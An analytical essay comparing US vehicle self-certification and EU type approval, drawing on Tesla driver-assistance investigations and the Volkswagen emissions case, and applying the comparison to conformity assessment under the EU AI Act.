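# US vehicle self-certification and EU type approval as models for AI conformity assessment

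## How US carmakers certify their own vehicles

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements that apply to it, whoever carries it out. Governments rely on it for toys, lifts, medical devices and cars, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends it to some AI systems. The procedures differ mainly in who judges whether the product conforms and in whether that judgement comes before or after the product goes on sale.

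The United States and the European Union settle those points differently, often for the same car. American law relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, without prior approval, and the regulator checks afterwards. European law relies on pre-market approval, in which nobody may sell the product until a regulator or an authorised body has accepted it. For cars, this takes the form of type approval, a public authority's decision that a representative vehicle design meets the rules. Anyone who writes rules for AI has to choose between these arrangements or mix them, and the United States has sixty years of experience with self-certification of cars.

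### The certificate and the label

A new family car sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, writes these performance rules under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). They cover such things as brake hoses, roof strength, child seats and the flammability of the interior. The first standards date from February 1967.

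Under section 30111 of title 49 of the US Code, every standard must be practicable, meet a need for motor vehicle safety and be stated in objective terms. James Owens, who was running NHTSA when he wrote a paper on its approach to new technology around the start of 2021, explains that an objective test is precise enough for anyone in the world with the means to repeat it and find out whether a given car passes. Self-certification could hardly work without such tests, because no official approves the car before sale, and the carmaker's engineers, a government contractor and perhaps a court must all reach the same answer from the same procedure. As a result, a standard cannot require a property that nobody can yet measure in this way, such as good judgement in traffic.

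The company then checks the car against the standards and decides for itself whether the results are good enough. NHTSA issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Under section 30115, the company may not issue a certificate if, exercising "reasonable care", it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. The certificate is therefore partly a claim about diligence. A carmaker that tested honestly but got the answer wrong has not necessarily broken the certification rule, though it must still recall the cars.

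The certificate is a label, usually beside the driver's door, on which the manufacturer states that the vehicle conforms to all applicable FMVSS. Little other paperwork is required. Every car needs a 17-character identification number, and the manufacturer must send NHTSA its name and a description of its products within 30 days after production begins. A new company can therefore build cars for weeks before NHTSA learns of it.

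NHTSA begins its own tests once a car is on sale. According to the agency's outline of the programme, which has run since 1968, it selects models each year, buys them from ordinary dealerships by competitive bid and contracts independent laboratories to test them. Buying at retail matters because a manufacturer might supply a test car that is better built than the ones customers get. NHTSA gives carmakers its step-by-step test procedures, but advises them to test more severely and warns that passing the procedures does not guarantee compliance. Because the agency tests only a sample of models, a model can go through its entire production run without a federal compliance test.

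If the car fails the test, the manufacturer may examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the laboratory's staff. NHTSA can open an investigation and tell the company that a recall looks necessary. The process becomes formal only if the company does not announce a recall. It then involves an initial decision, a public hearing and a final decision by the head of the agency.

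### Defects that no standard covers

A vehicle's failure to meet an FMVSS is a noncompliance. US law treats this separately from a safety-related defect, a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety whether or not any FMVSS covers it, so a car that meets every standard can still have a defect.

The power over defects is important because, by Owens's account, the standards cover only "a relatively small part" of vehicles and their equipment. Everything else is subject to one requirement, that it not present an unreasonable risk. Because this requirement applies to any component, NHTSA can act against a new technology without first writing a new rule. But defects are harder to prove than noncompliance. A laboratory can find a noncompliance in a single car before anyone is harmed, while showing an unreasonable risk generally takes a pattern of failures on the road, which NHTSA has to wait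 for when a feature is new.

NHTSA identifies patterns of possible defects from owners' complaints, news stories and reports that manufacturers have to file. Anyone may also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA then has 120 days to grant or deny the request (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026). The agency's Office of Defects Investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation. If that evaluation supports the concern, the office moves to an engineering analysis, in which it runs its own tests and sends the company long demands for data. Some inquiries end without a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation, begun in 2022, of drivers' complaints about unexpected slowing, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The evaluation covered 695,000 Teslas (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*,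 2026).

Once the company or NHTSA finds a defect or noncompliance, the company must carry out a recall, notifying owners and remedying the fault free of charge. A company that fails to notify owners or the agency risks civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation, according to NHTSA's handbook, revised in May 2026. The handbook also lists a maximum of $135,828 for a related series of violations, but that figure appears to be missing its last three digits. It is only five times the penalty for one violation, and *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) put the sum at stake in a single order at $139 million. Even that sum is modest compared with a large carmaker's revenue.

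### Why the standards come late

Owens defends the delay between new technology and new standards. By law, NHTSA may only issue a standard with an objective test, and it cannot devise one while designs are still changing and performance is uncertain. It also cannot tell at that stage whether a mandate would improve safety. So, he writes, "regulations must necessarily follow technological maturity." Industry develops a technology, and NHTSA studies it and then mandates it once it has proved effective, as happened with electronic stability control.

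He points to early seat belts, which held passengers so tightly that they passed too much of a crash's energy to the internal organs. NHTSA also mandated air bags before it understood the early designs well enough, and they killed or seriously injured people who sat close to the steering wheel, many of them women. He adds that regulation raises the price of new cars and keeps people in old ones, although a person's chances of surviving a serious crash are about twice as good in a new or newer vehicle as in one that is 18 years old or more.

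This is a good argument against premature mandates but a weaker one for letting companies sell immature technology. The air bag cases show what can happen when a regulator requires a poorly understood device in every car, and a carmaker that chooses to put one into two million cars runs a similar risk. Part of the difficulty comes from the Safety Act itself. A regulator with the power to judge one design at a time could ask for evidence about that design without first writing a test for all designs. Owens answers that the defect power protects the public in the meantime, but that protection depends heavily on how well recalls work.

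Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, two legal scholars who have followed NHTSA for decades, find that recalls have no demonstrable systemic effect on safety. Their history *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) described an agency that had drifted from writing standards to pursuing recalls, in part because judges scrutinized its rules closely but mostly upheld its recalls. Even so, a recall can fix a dangerous part in a particular car, and the fear of one may make engineers more careful in ways that crash statistics can't isolate. But the burden of proof seems to lie with those who rely on recalls. US traffic deaths fell from 4.74 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1970 to 1.1 in 2019, but Owens, who gives those figures, credits safer vehicles, changed social norms and better driving laws, and makes no separate claim for recalls.

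### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Driver-assistance software is a hard test of the defect power. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles traffic lights, turns and city streets. Tesla classes both as "Level 2" systems, which means the driver must supervise at all times and remains responsible for the driving. Tesla needed no federal approval to release either system, and it can change them overnight by sending an update to cars it has already sold. In the European Union, it had to get an authority's approval first.

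NHTSA upgraded its Autopilot inquiry to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant, which left 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. In 111, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, and in 145 it left the road on a slippery surface. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the investigators blamed a mismatch between the confidence drivers were encouraged to place in Autopilot and its controls, which were too weak to keep them attentive. They identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

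The system in these cars worked more or less as Tesla had designed it, and the defect lay in how people behaved when using it. No objective FMVSS test written in advance would probably have caught that. The open-ended American definition of a defect did cover it, as the definition's defenders hope it will in such cases.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of all 2,031,220 vehicles with Autopilot, conceding that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", and sent out a software update with more effective warnings. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of them, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a dealer visit seldom approach that rate. But the rate doesn't measure whether the update worked. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed its earlier investigation, NHTSA opened a new one into the fix, described in *Recall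 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and when it tested cars with the camera obscured, it could find no difference in when the warnings began. More than two and a half years later, NHTSA appears to have reached no decision.

Tesla recalled earlier versions of Full Self-Driving in 2022 and 2023, and two larger investigations of it are now under way. One concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, a design change that needed no outside approval. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October 2024 and by March 2026 had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software failed to detect that the cameras' visibility was impaired or warned the driver too late. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway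 Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) dates the fatal crash to 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its crash report seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on an update the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

A regulator that acts after sale depends heavily on what the company records and hands over. Tesla told the investigators that limits in its data kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency moved to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million at the start, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. The agency has also demanded more data. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026),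 it requested, among much else, every communication about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

NHTSA opened the other investigation on 7 October 2025 to examine whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In most reports, cars entered junctions against a red light or moved into oncoming lanes. Several reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA formally demanded data that December in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), and the case appears to be still open.

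Even a fatal crash may provide little evidence about a car's safety. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman standing inside. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as using an automated driving feature. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal accident investigator, then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Outsiders can rarely check such cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths that November, but the federal records behind the story contained redactions.

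### Cars without a steering wheel

When Owens wrote, federal rules did not prevent automated driving itself. But vehicles with unusual designs could conflict with the existing FMVSS, some of which cover controls and mirrors that a driverless car may not have. A company with such a design can ask NHTSA for an exemption, or certify the car anyway and argue that the conflicting standards do not apply.

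Both approaches were in use in 2026. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, petitioned NHTSA for an exemption and won approval in July, while Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab itself (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). An exemption reverses the usual American order because the regulator decides first. It also gives NHTSA more control afterwards. Owens recounts that NHTSA used waivers to let more than 100 automated vehicles run in research and demonstration projects, and that after safety incidents it suspended operations until the operator had understood the cause and dealt with the risk. NHTSA has no permission to suspend when a car is self-certified, so it has to build a case instead.

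On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind their certification. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA wants to know, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain FMVSS did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Less than two weeks after opening the audit, the agency ordered Tesla to prove compliance under oath. Tesla answered all 21 questions, but the public version of its reply contains no information (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, 2026).

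On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition about speeding by Tesla's robotaxis, and it opened a file on the petition on 9 October, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The evidence so far is four incidents and no crashes, and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

NHTSA may drop the requirement for manual controls. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, questioned in July 2026 whether driverless cars still need them, according to Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*. If the agency drops the requirement, companies could certify designs like the Cybercab without an exemption or a disputed reading of the rules. States would still regulate how the cars operate on their roads. At the federal level, the driving software would be subject only to the law on defects unless NHTSA writes a standard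 for automated driving or Congress adopts one of the proposals to give the agency pre-market approval powers.

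## How the European Union approves a vehicle before sale

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, which has applied since September 2020, sets the rules for type approval. A type is a group of vehicles that share the same essential design, so one approval can cover hundreds of thousands of cars.

### From application to certificate

A company that plans to build a hatchback in Spain applies to an approval authority, the national body in a member state that grants, refuses or withdraws type approval. The company may file only one application for the type, in one member state, with a folder of drawings, photographs and data. The authority can also demand access to any software and algorithms in the car that it considers necessary for its work. An American carmaker provides no comparable documents or access before sale.

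A technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the approval authority, then tests examples of the car. The manufacturer supplies the test cars, whereas NHTSA buys its own from dealers. Where the rules allow a range of test conditions, the technical service may pick any value within it, which makes it a little harder to tune a car to the test. For some requirements, the authority may accept computer simulations instead of physical tests. The authority must also check that the factory can keep building cars that match the approved type.

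If the authority finds that a vehicle type presents a serious risk to safety, it must refuse approval, even if the type complies with all the rules. US regulators have a similar power over safety-related defects, but the EU authority uses its power before anyone has bought the car. The EU power is probably harder to use, because without crash reports the authority has to foresee a danger that the people who wrote the rules missed.

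If the authority is satisfied, it issues a type-approval certificate, and the other 26 member states must let the car onto their markets, with a few exceptions. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car, declaring that it matches the approved type and meets the rules in force when it was built. Officials do not inspect each car. An employee with the authority to legally bind the company must sign the certificate. Since July 2026, manufacturers have had to send these certificates to the approval authority in electronic form.

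European approval also relies on the manufacturer's word for every car, but the claim is narrower than the one on an American label. The manufacturer mainly vouches that the car is the same as one that somebody else has tested.

### Checks on production and on cars already sold

The approval authority keeps checking after it issues the certificate. It takes samples at the factory at least once every three years, unless a specific rule sets another interval, and can withdraw the approval if production no longer matches the approved design. The manufacturer must report any change to the details on file, and the authority decides whether to update the paperwork, order new tests or require a new application. For software, this review of changes may be the largest practical difference between the two systems. Tesla, for example, did not need approval to drop radar from its American cars.

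Every member state must also have a market surveillance authority, which checks vehicles on sale and in use. Under the 2018 regulation, the authority must run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered in the country, with a minimum of five. A country with two million new registrations must therefore run at least 50 tests, which is few for a market with hundreds of models.

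If the surveillance authority finds a serious risk or a breach of the rules, it orders the company to fix the problem. If the company does too little, or the danger is urgent, national authorities can stop sales or recall the cars. They then notify the other member states, which must take similar action unless one of them or the European Commission, the EU's executive, objects within a month. If there is an objection, the Commission decides for the whole Union. Owners pay nothing for the repair. This process is close to NHTSA's, and European carmakers have much the same duty as American ones to act on their own if they discover a fault.

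### Who picks the authority and who pays

The company with the Spanish hatchback doesn't have to apply in Spain. A certificate from Luxembourg or the Netherlands also allows it to sell the car in all 27 member states, and under the regulation a carmaker can apply in any of them, regardless of where it builds or sells most of its cars. The arrangement follows from the single market, because the alternatives are 27 separate approvals or one central agency, which the member states have never created for cars.

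It also makes the authorities compete for applications. An authority known as slow or strict can lose work, and the fees that come with it, to authorities in other countries. The regulation partly addresses this by barring a company from taking the same type to another country after a refusal, a withdrawn approval, or dropping its own application. But the company can still apply first to whichever authority it expects to be most accommodating.

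Manufacturers pay the fees for type approval, and in practice they usually hire the technical service themselves, often a commercial testing firm. The laboratory therefore depends on the companies whose products it judges. To limit this dependence, the regulation requires technical services to be free of financial pressure, limits each designation to five years and requires an inspection of their premises at least every 30 months. These rules control competence and procedure, but they don't remove the incentive to keep a good customer. For certain tests, a carmaker's own laboratory can serve as the technical service if it is accredited and has no part in designing or building the cars.

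### How Volkswagen's diesels passed

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained software that could detect an emissions test. About 8.5 million of them were in Europe and had type approval. The European laboratory test ran cars on rollers through a fixed, published pattern of speeds. When the software detected test conditions, it ran the exhaust controls properly. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

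The technical services may well have measured everything correctly, but their results were true only in the laboratory. No European approval authority uncovered the software, even though EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 2007 and the Commission's own research centre had found by 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in tests.

Outside researchers made the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on American roads. In 2014 the engineers reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ran tests and questioned Volkswagen, which offered other explanations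 for more than a year.

US self-certification applies to safety rules, but under the Clean Air Act a carmaker may not sell a car until the EPA has certified its emissions. Volkswagen held those certificates too, so pre-market approval failed in both places, and the discovery of its cheating in the United States can't be credited to self-certification. The power to withhold approval also seems to have helped end the affair, because Volkswagen confessed only after American regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels. The case supports independent testing under conditions that the manufacturer cannot predict, but it doesn't show whether self-certification would have done any better.

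The EU responded by adding on-road emissions tests from 2017 and adopting the 2018 regulation. Manufacturers may no longer design any part of a vehicle to hide a breach of the rules by performing differently during tests. They must give qualified outsiders the data needed to repeat the approval tests, which should make it easier to do what the West Virginia engineers did. The Commission can now test cars itself, and any technical service it hires must not be the one that did the original test. It can also order EU-wide recalls and fine a company up to €30,000 per vehicle. For 500,000 cars, the maximum fine would be €15 billion, whereas US safety law caps the total penalty for a related series of violations.

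Most of these reforms strengthen control after approval. The manufacturer still chooses which national authority makes the original decision. The Commission now audits each authority's procedures, normally once every five years, but it may spend no more than three days on site. A country may also keep its approval and surveillance authorities within one organisation if it manages them separately. A company that cheats is now more likely to be caught, though perhaps not much earlier.

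### Technology that the rules do not cover

An authority checks a car against existing rules, but some new technologies conflict with them. Article 39 of the regulation allows a manufacturer to seek approval for such a technology. The manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible with a rule and what it has done to make the car at least as safe as the rule would have. It must also submit test results that prove the car is that safe.

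An authority that accepts the proof may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, which other member states can choose to accept. The Commission must authorise an exemption for it to apply across the Union. It first needs the support of the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the population, must vote in favour. The Commission can limit the number of vehicles covered. Once it authorises an exemption, it must start work on changing the rule that made the exemption necessary, so each exemption should lead to a general standard.

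The robotaxi company Zoox was in roughly this position in the United States, but Tesla was not, because no Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) blocked Full Self-Driving. In Europe, a UN regulation on driver assistance already set limits that Tesla's software exceeded.

### Tesla's software in Europe

The Dutch approval authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. Tesla had sold the American version since late 2020. The Dutch decision followed 18 months of testing and drew on 1.6 million kilometres of European road data and more than 400 compliance requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). The Next Web describes the approval as one under UN Regulation 171, the rule for driver assistance. However, the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel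 while they watch the road, and it does not fully comply with that regulation (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*, 2026), so RDW also relied on Article 39. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on motorways, already had an approval through Article 39, according to RDW.

Proof of equivalent safety is hard to produce for such a system. At the 2019 US death rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, ordinary traffic would have to cover roughly 90 times the distance Tesla drove in Europe to cause one death on average. An authority can learn a good deal from Tesla's European test about braking, lane keeping and how often drivers have to intervene, but almost nothing directly about fatal crashes. Tesla later spoke of "billions of kilometers", which heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* took to mean worldwide data. But RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable.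 If so, Tesla's American mileage, crashes and recalls are all weak evidence of how safe the European version is.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, issued after questions in the Dutch parliament in June, says the authority analysed data from cars driven in Europe and collected its own. RDW also used data from recent Teslas without the software, presumably for comparison, and continues to monitor the system on the road.

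Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, sent a letter, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), objecting to hands-off use and to manoeuvres that the car begins by itself. It wrote that some functions appeared to go beyond even a planned extension of UN Regulation 171 that it already thought unsafe. Two weeks later, ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) complained that an unelected committee, acting behind closed doors, might open Europe's cities and rural roads to hands-off driving on the basis of one national approval. The committee's members represent elected governments, but the complaint about secrecy is fair. Outsiders can read NHTSA's investigation summaries and many of its letters to Tesla, while the best-known objection from a European authority became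 public through a freedom of information request.

That objection came from the Swedish Transport Administration. The software let drivers set a margin by which the car would exceed the speed limit, and in a letter of 30 April the administration urged the committee to vote no unless Tesla removed this function. It argued that "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, casts Sweden's vote and had not settled its position in June, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Estonian and Danish officials disagreed with the objection, reasoning that the driver remains responsible under a supervised system, including for the car's speed.

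The Danish and Estonian argument is sound on liability, but it doesn't settle whether the design is safe. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation concerned drivers who were legally responsible and still failed to pay attention. An authority can also see and judge a function for breaking the speed limit before the vehicle is sold, without waiting for crashes.

Tesla gave way on much of this. It cut the maximum margin above the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. Drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the system warns inattentive drivers sooner. Tesla also renamed the system from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. By early December about a dozen member states, most recently Italy, had recognised the Dutch approval, but Germany had not. Jakobi reports that the Commission was preparing a draft decision and had written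 in a letter that everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary.

The committee had met twice without a vote, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026). In late November the Commission moved the next meeting to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). A vote that day is likely, though ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) calls it only possible. On 4 December France, one of the strongest critics, announced that it would vote yes. It had asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Because of France's size, its support makes approval considerably more likely.

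Under Article 39, RDW must revoke its approval six months after the Commission formally refuses authorisation. Journalists generally assume that the national approvals will lapse if the vote fails, but a failed vote alone does not appear to be enough. If the committee reaches no majority either way, the Commission may not adopt its draft, and the article sets no deadline for revocation. A deadlock could leave the software legal in a dozen countries and unapproved in the rest.

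European governments obtained changes to the software before allowing it throughout the Union, and they didn't need a pattern of crashes to do so. But Dutch, Italian and other drivers were already using it when the changes were made. European drivers also waited more than five years longer than Americans for the software. Whether that delay helped or harmed them depends on whether the software prevents or causes crashes, which is not yet clear from the public evidence.

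### Cars that drive without supervision

Tesla's system still needs an attentive driver. For vehicles that drive themselves in defined settings, such as shuttles on fixed routes, the EU adopted Regulation 2022/1426, its first type-approval rules for automated driving systems. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines how the regulation addresses software whose behaviour nobody can fully verify in a laboratory. As with other algorithms, the software's workings may be secret or too complex to follow. Eriksson adds that a car's behaviour is also uncertain because it emerges from encounters with other road users in an open environment.

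The regulation therefore limits each system to an "operational design domain", the roads and conditions for which the manufacturer has designed it. Authorities then judge how the whole vehicle behaves in a set of traffic scenarios, whereas traditional approval examines the mechanism of each component. They also rely more on road tests and on surveillance after approval. Eriksson argues that this last change dissolves the boundary between testing and deployment. In Eriksson's account, approval never resolves the uncertainty, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market, and the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

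"Experiment" is a strong word, since every new product is an experiment to some extent. Engineers also learned about early air bags from crashes. The criticism is stronger here because pedestrians and cyclists cannot decline to take part, and because the authority knows that important questions remain open when it approves the car. Still, limiting where a vehicle may drive and testing it in difficult scenarios first probably removes some of the worst risks before the public is exposed to them. American federal law requires neither step before a company sells a self-certified car. How well the European approach works will depend on what the authorities learn afterwards, which requires the kind of crash data that NHTSA has struggled to get from Tesla.

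## Which parts of the EU AI Act resemble each system

The European Union approves cars before sale, but its AI Act mostly doesn't treat AI the same way. The Act requires a conformity assessment before sale only for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, usually carries out the assessment itself.

The Act follows EU product-safety law rather than vehicle type approval. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the first draft's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for product-safety laws. Under these laws, which cover products as varied as toys and lifts, manufacturers declare the conformity of many products themselves. Riskier products generally need a notified body, which is an independent organisation, often a private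 firm, designated to assess products under EU law. Unlike a car's design, the design of these products is not approved by a public authority.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Nearest counterpart for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other stand-alone high-risk uses | The provider | US self-certification |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | US self-certification, if the provider does it |
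| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body, or a public authority if police or migration authorities will use the system | EU type approval, loosely |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | Somewhere between the two |
| AI in cars | An approval authority | EU type approval |
| General-purpose models | Nobody | US self-certification, without the certificate |

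### Biometrics, medical devices and cars

A stand-alone system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which has eight headings, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. For seven of the eight, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, in which the provider checks its own system and declares that it conforms.

Biometrics, which covers remote facial recognition, software that sorts people by bodily traits, and emotion recognition, is the exception. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that, once officially referenced, give those who follow them a presumption of conformity with the law. A provider of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has fully applied these standards or, where they are lacking, "common specifications" written by the Commission. Otherwise a notified body must examine the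 provider's quality management and technical documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place, which is probably as near as the Act comes to type approval.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to make the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, responsible for the outside assessment of some biometric systems. It applies when a provider builds a system that needs such an assessment on its own general-purpose model or into a very large online platform. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, and the provider pays for it. An approval authority and a technical service divide the work on a car in much the same way, except that under the Act the Commission appears to pick the assessor, so the provider can't choose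 its own.

AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, follows that product's own assessment procedure. It counts as high-risk only if the product already needs third-party assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, think this rule is a mistake because the product's class reflects its dangers without AI. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of testing organisations, but they do not write on its behalf. Their most worrying example is custom-made medical software that informs life-and-death diagnoses. Medical-device law can exempt it from third-party assessment, in which case the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply either.

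They also complained that some product procedures examined the product but not the maker's quality management, and that the Commission's proposed remedy risked examining quality management but not the product. The final Omnibus requires examining both, which addresses this complaint but not the one about classification.

The Act directly changes very little for cars. Under Article 2(2), AI in vehicles, aircraft and the other products listed in Section B of Annex I stays under the law for those products. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules under the type-approval regulation, but it has no deadline for writing them. A driver-assistance system like Tesla's will therefore still need approval from an authority such as the Dutch RDW, and cannot go through internal control instead. In July the Omnibus moved machinery into Section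 B and required the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

### A hiring system under internal control

The provider of an AI system for a use listed in Annex III must first decide whether the system counts as high-risk. It may conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow clerical task. The provider must then write down its reasoning and register the system, but it doesn't need anyone's approval before selling it. Tesla made a comparable judgement when it decided that certain federal safety standards (FMVSS) did not apply to its Cybercab. Software that ranks job applicants is covered by Annex III because recruitment is a listed use, but it can't use this exception because it profiles people.

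The company therefore follows the steps in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. It first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act. This system consists of the written procedures by which the company designs, tests and monitors its products and assigns responsibility for them. American law has no such requirement for carmakers. Beyond the duty of reasonable care, they are largely free to organise their engineers as they choose.

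The company then prepares the technical documentation, a file that describes the software, the data behind it, the tests and how a recruiter can oversee it. The company examines the file to judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. The file must exist before sale and be clear enough for an authority to assess compliance from it. NHTSA, by contrast, had to order Tesla to explain the basis of the Cybercab's certification after the cars were in service.

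The company then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys. Together, these serve the same purpose as the certification label beside an American car's door. The company must also register the software in an EU database before sale, whereas a new American carmaker may notify NHTSA after starting production.

Once the software is on the market, the company must collect information on how it performs and report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This is where hiring differs most from driving. A crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use such software, but an applicant it wrongly ranks 300th gets the same rejection letter as everybody else and has little reason to complain. NHTSA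 found the weakness in Autopilot by studying hundreds of crashes, and it is hard to see where a European authority would get comparable evidence for hiring.

If the company later makes a "substantial modification" to the software, the system needs a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, gives the definition as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under internal control, the company decides whether it has made such a change and repeats the assessment itself. In this respect it is closer to an American carmaker than to a European one, whose approval authority reviews such changes.

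National market surveillance authorities can investigate the software and order corrections. Under Article 82 they can act even against a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk, much as NHTSA can act on a safety-related defect. Unlike type-approval law for cars, however, the Act sets no minimum number of checks.

### Requirements without agreed tests

A company that makes hiring software certifies its product against vaguer requirements than an American carmaker does. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, sufficiently representative training data and effective human oversight. The company must test its software against measures and thresholds that it chooses in advance.

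Suppose the software recommends men and women at equal rates but makes more mistakes about women. Whether that is acceptable depends on which measure a laboratory uses and how large a gap it tolerates, so two honest laboratories could reach opposite verdicts. The objective tests in an FMVSS are meant to prevent such disagreements.

The Act's requirements have more in common with the American prohibition of unreasonable risk. American carmakers do not have to certify that they have met that open-ended duty, but the AI Act requires companies to declare in advance that they have met requirements almost as open-ended. Authorities will find such a declaration hard to disprove, and a careful company may struggle to know when it has done enough.

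Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the first one appeared in October 2026 and the rest were still in development. That standard covers quality management, so it describes how a provider should organise its work, as if a carmaker had rules for running its factory but no crash test.

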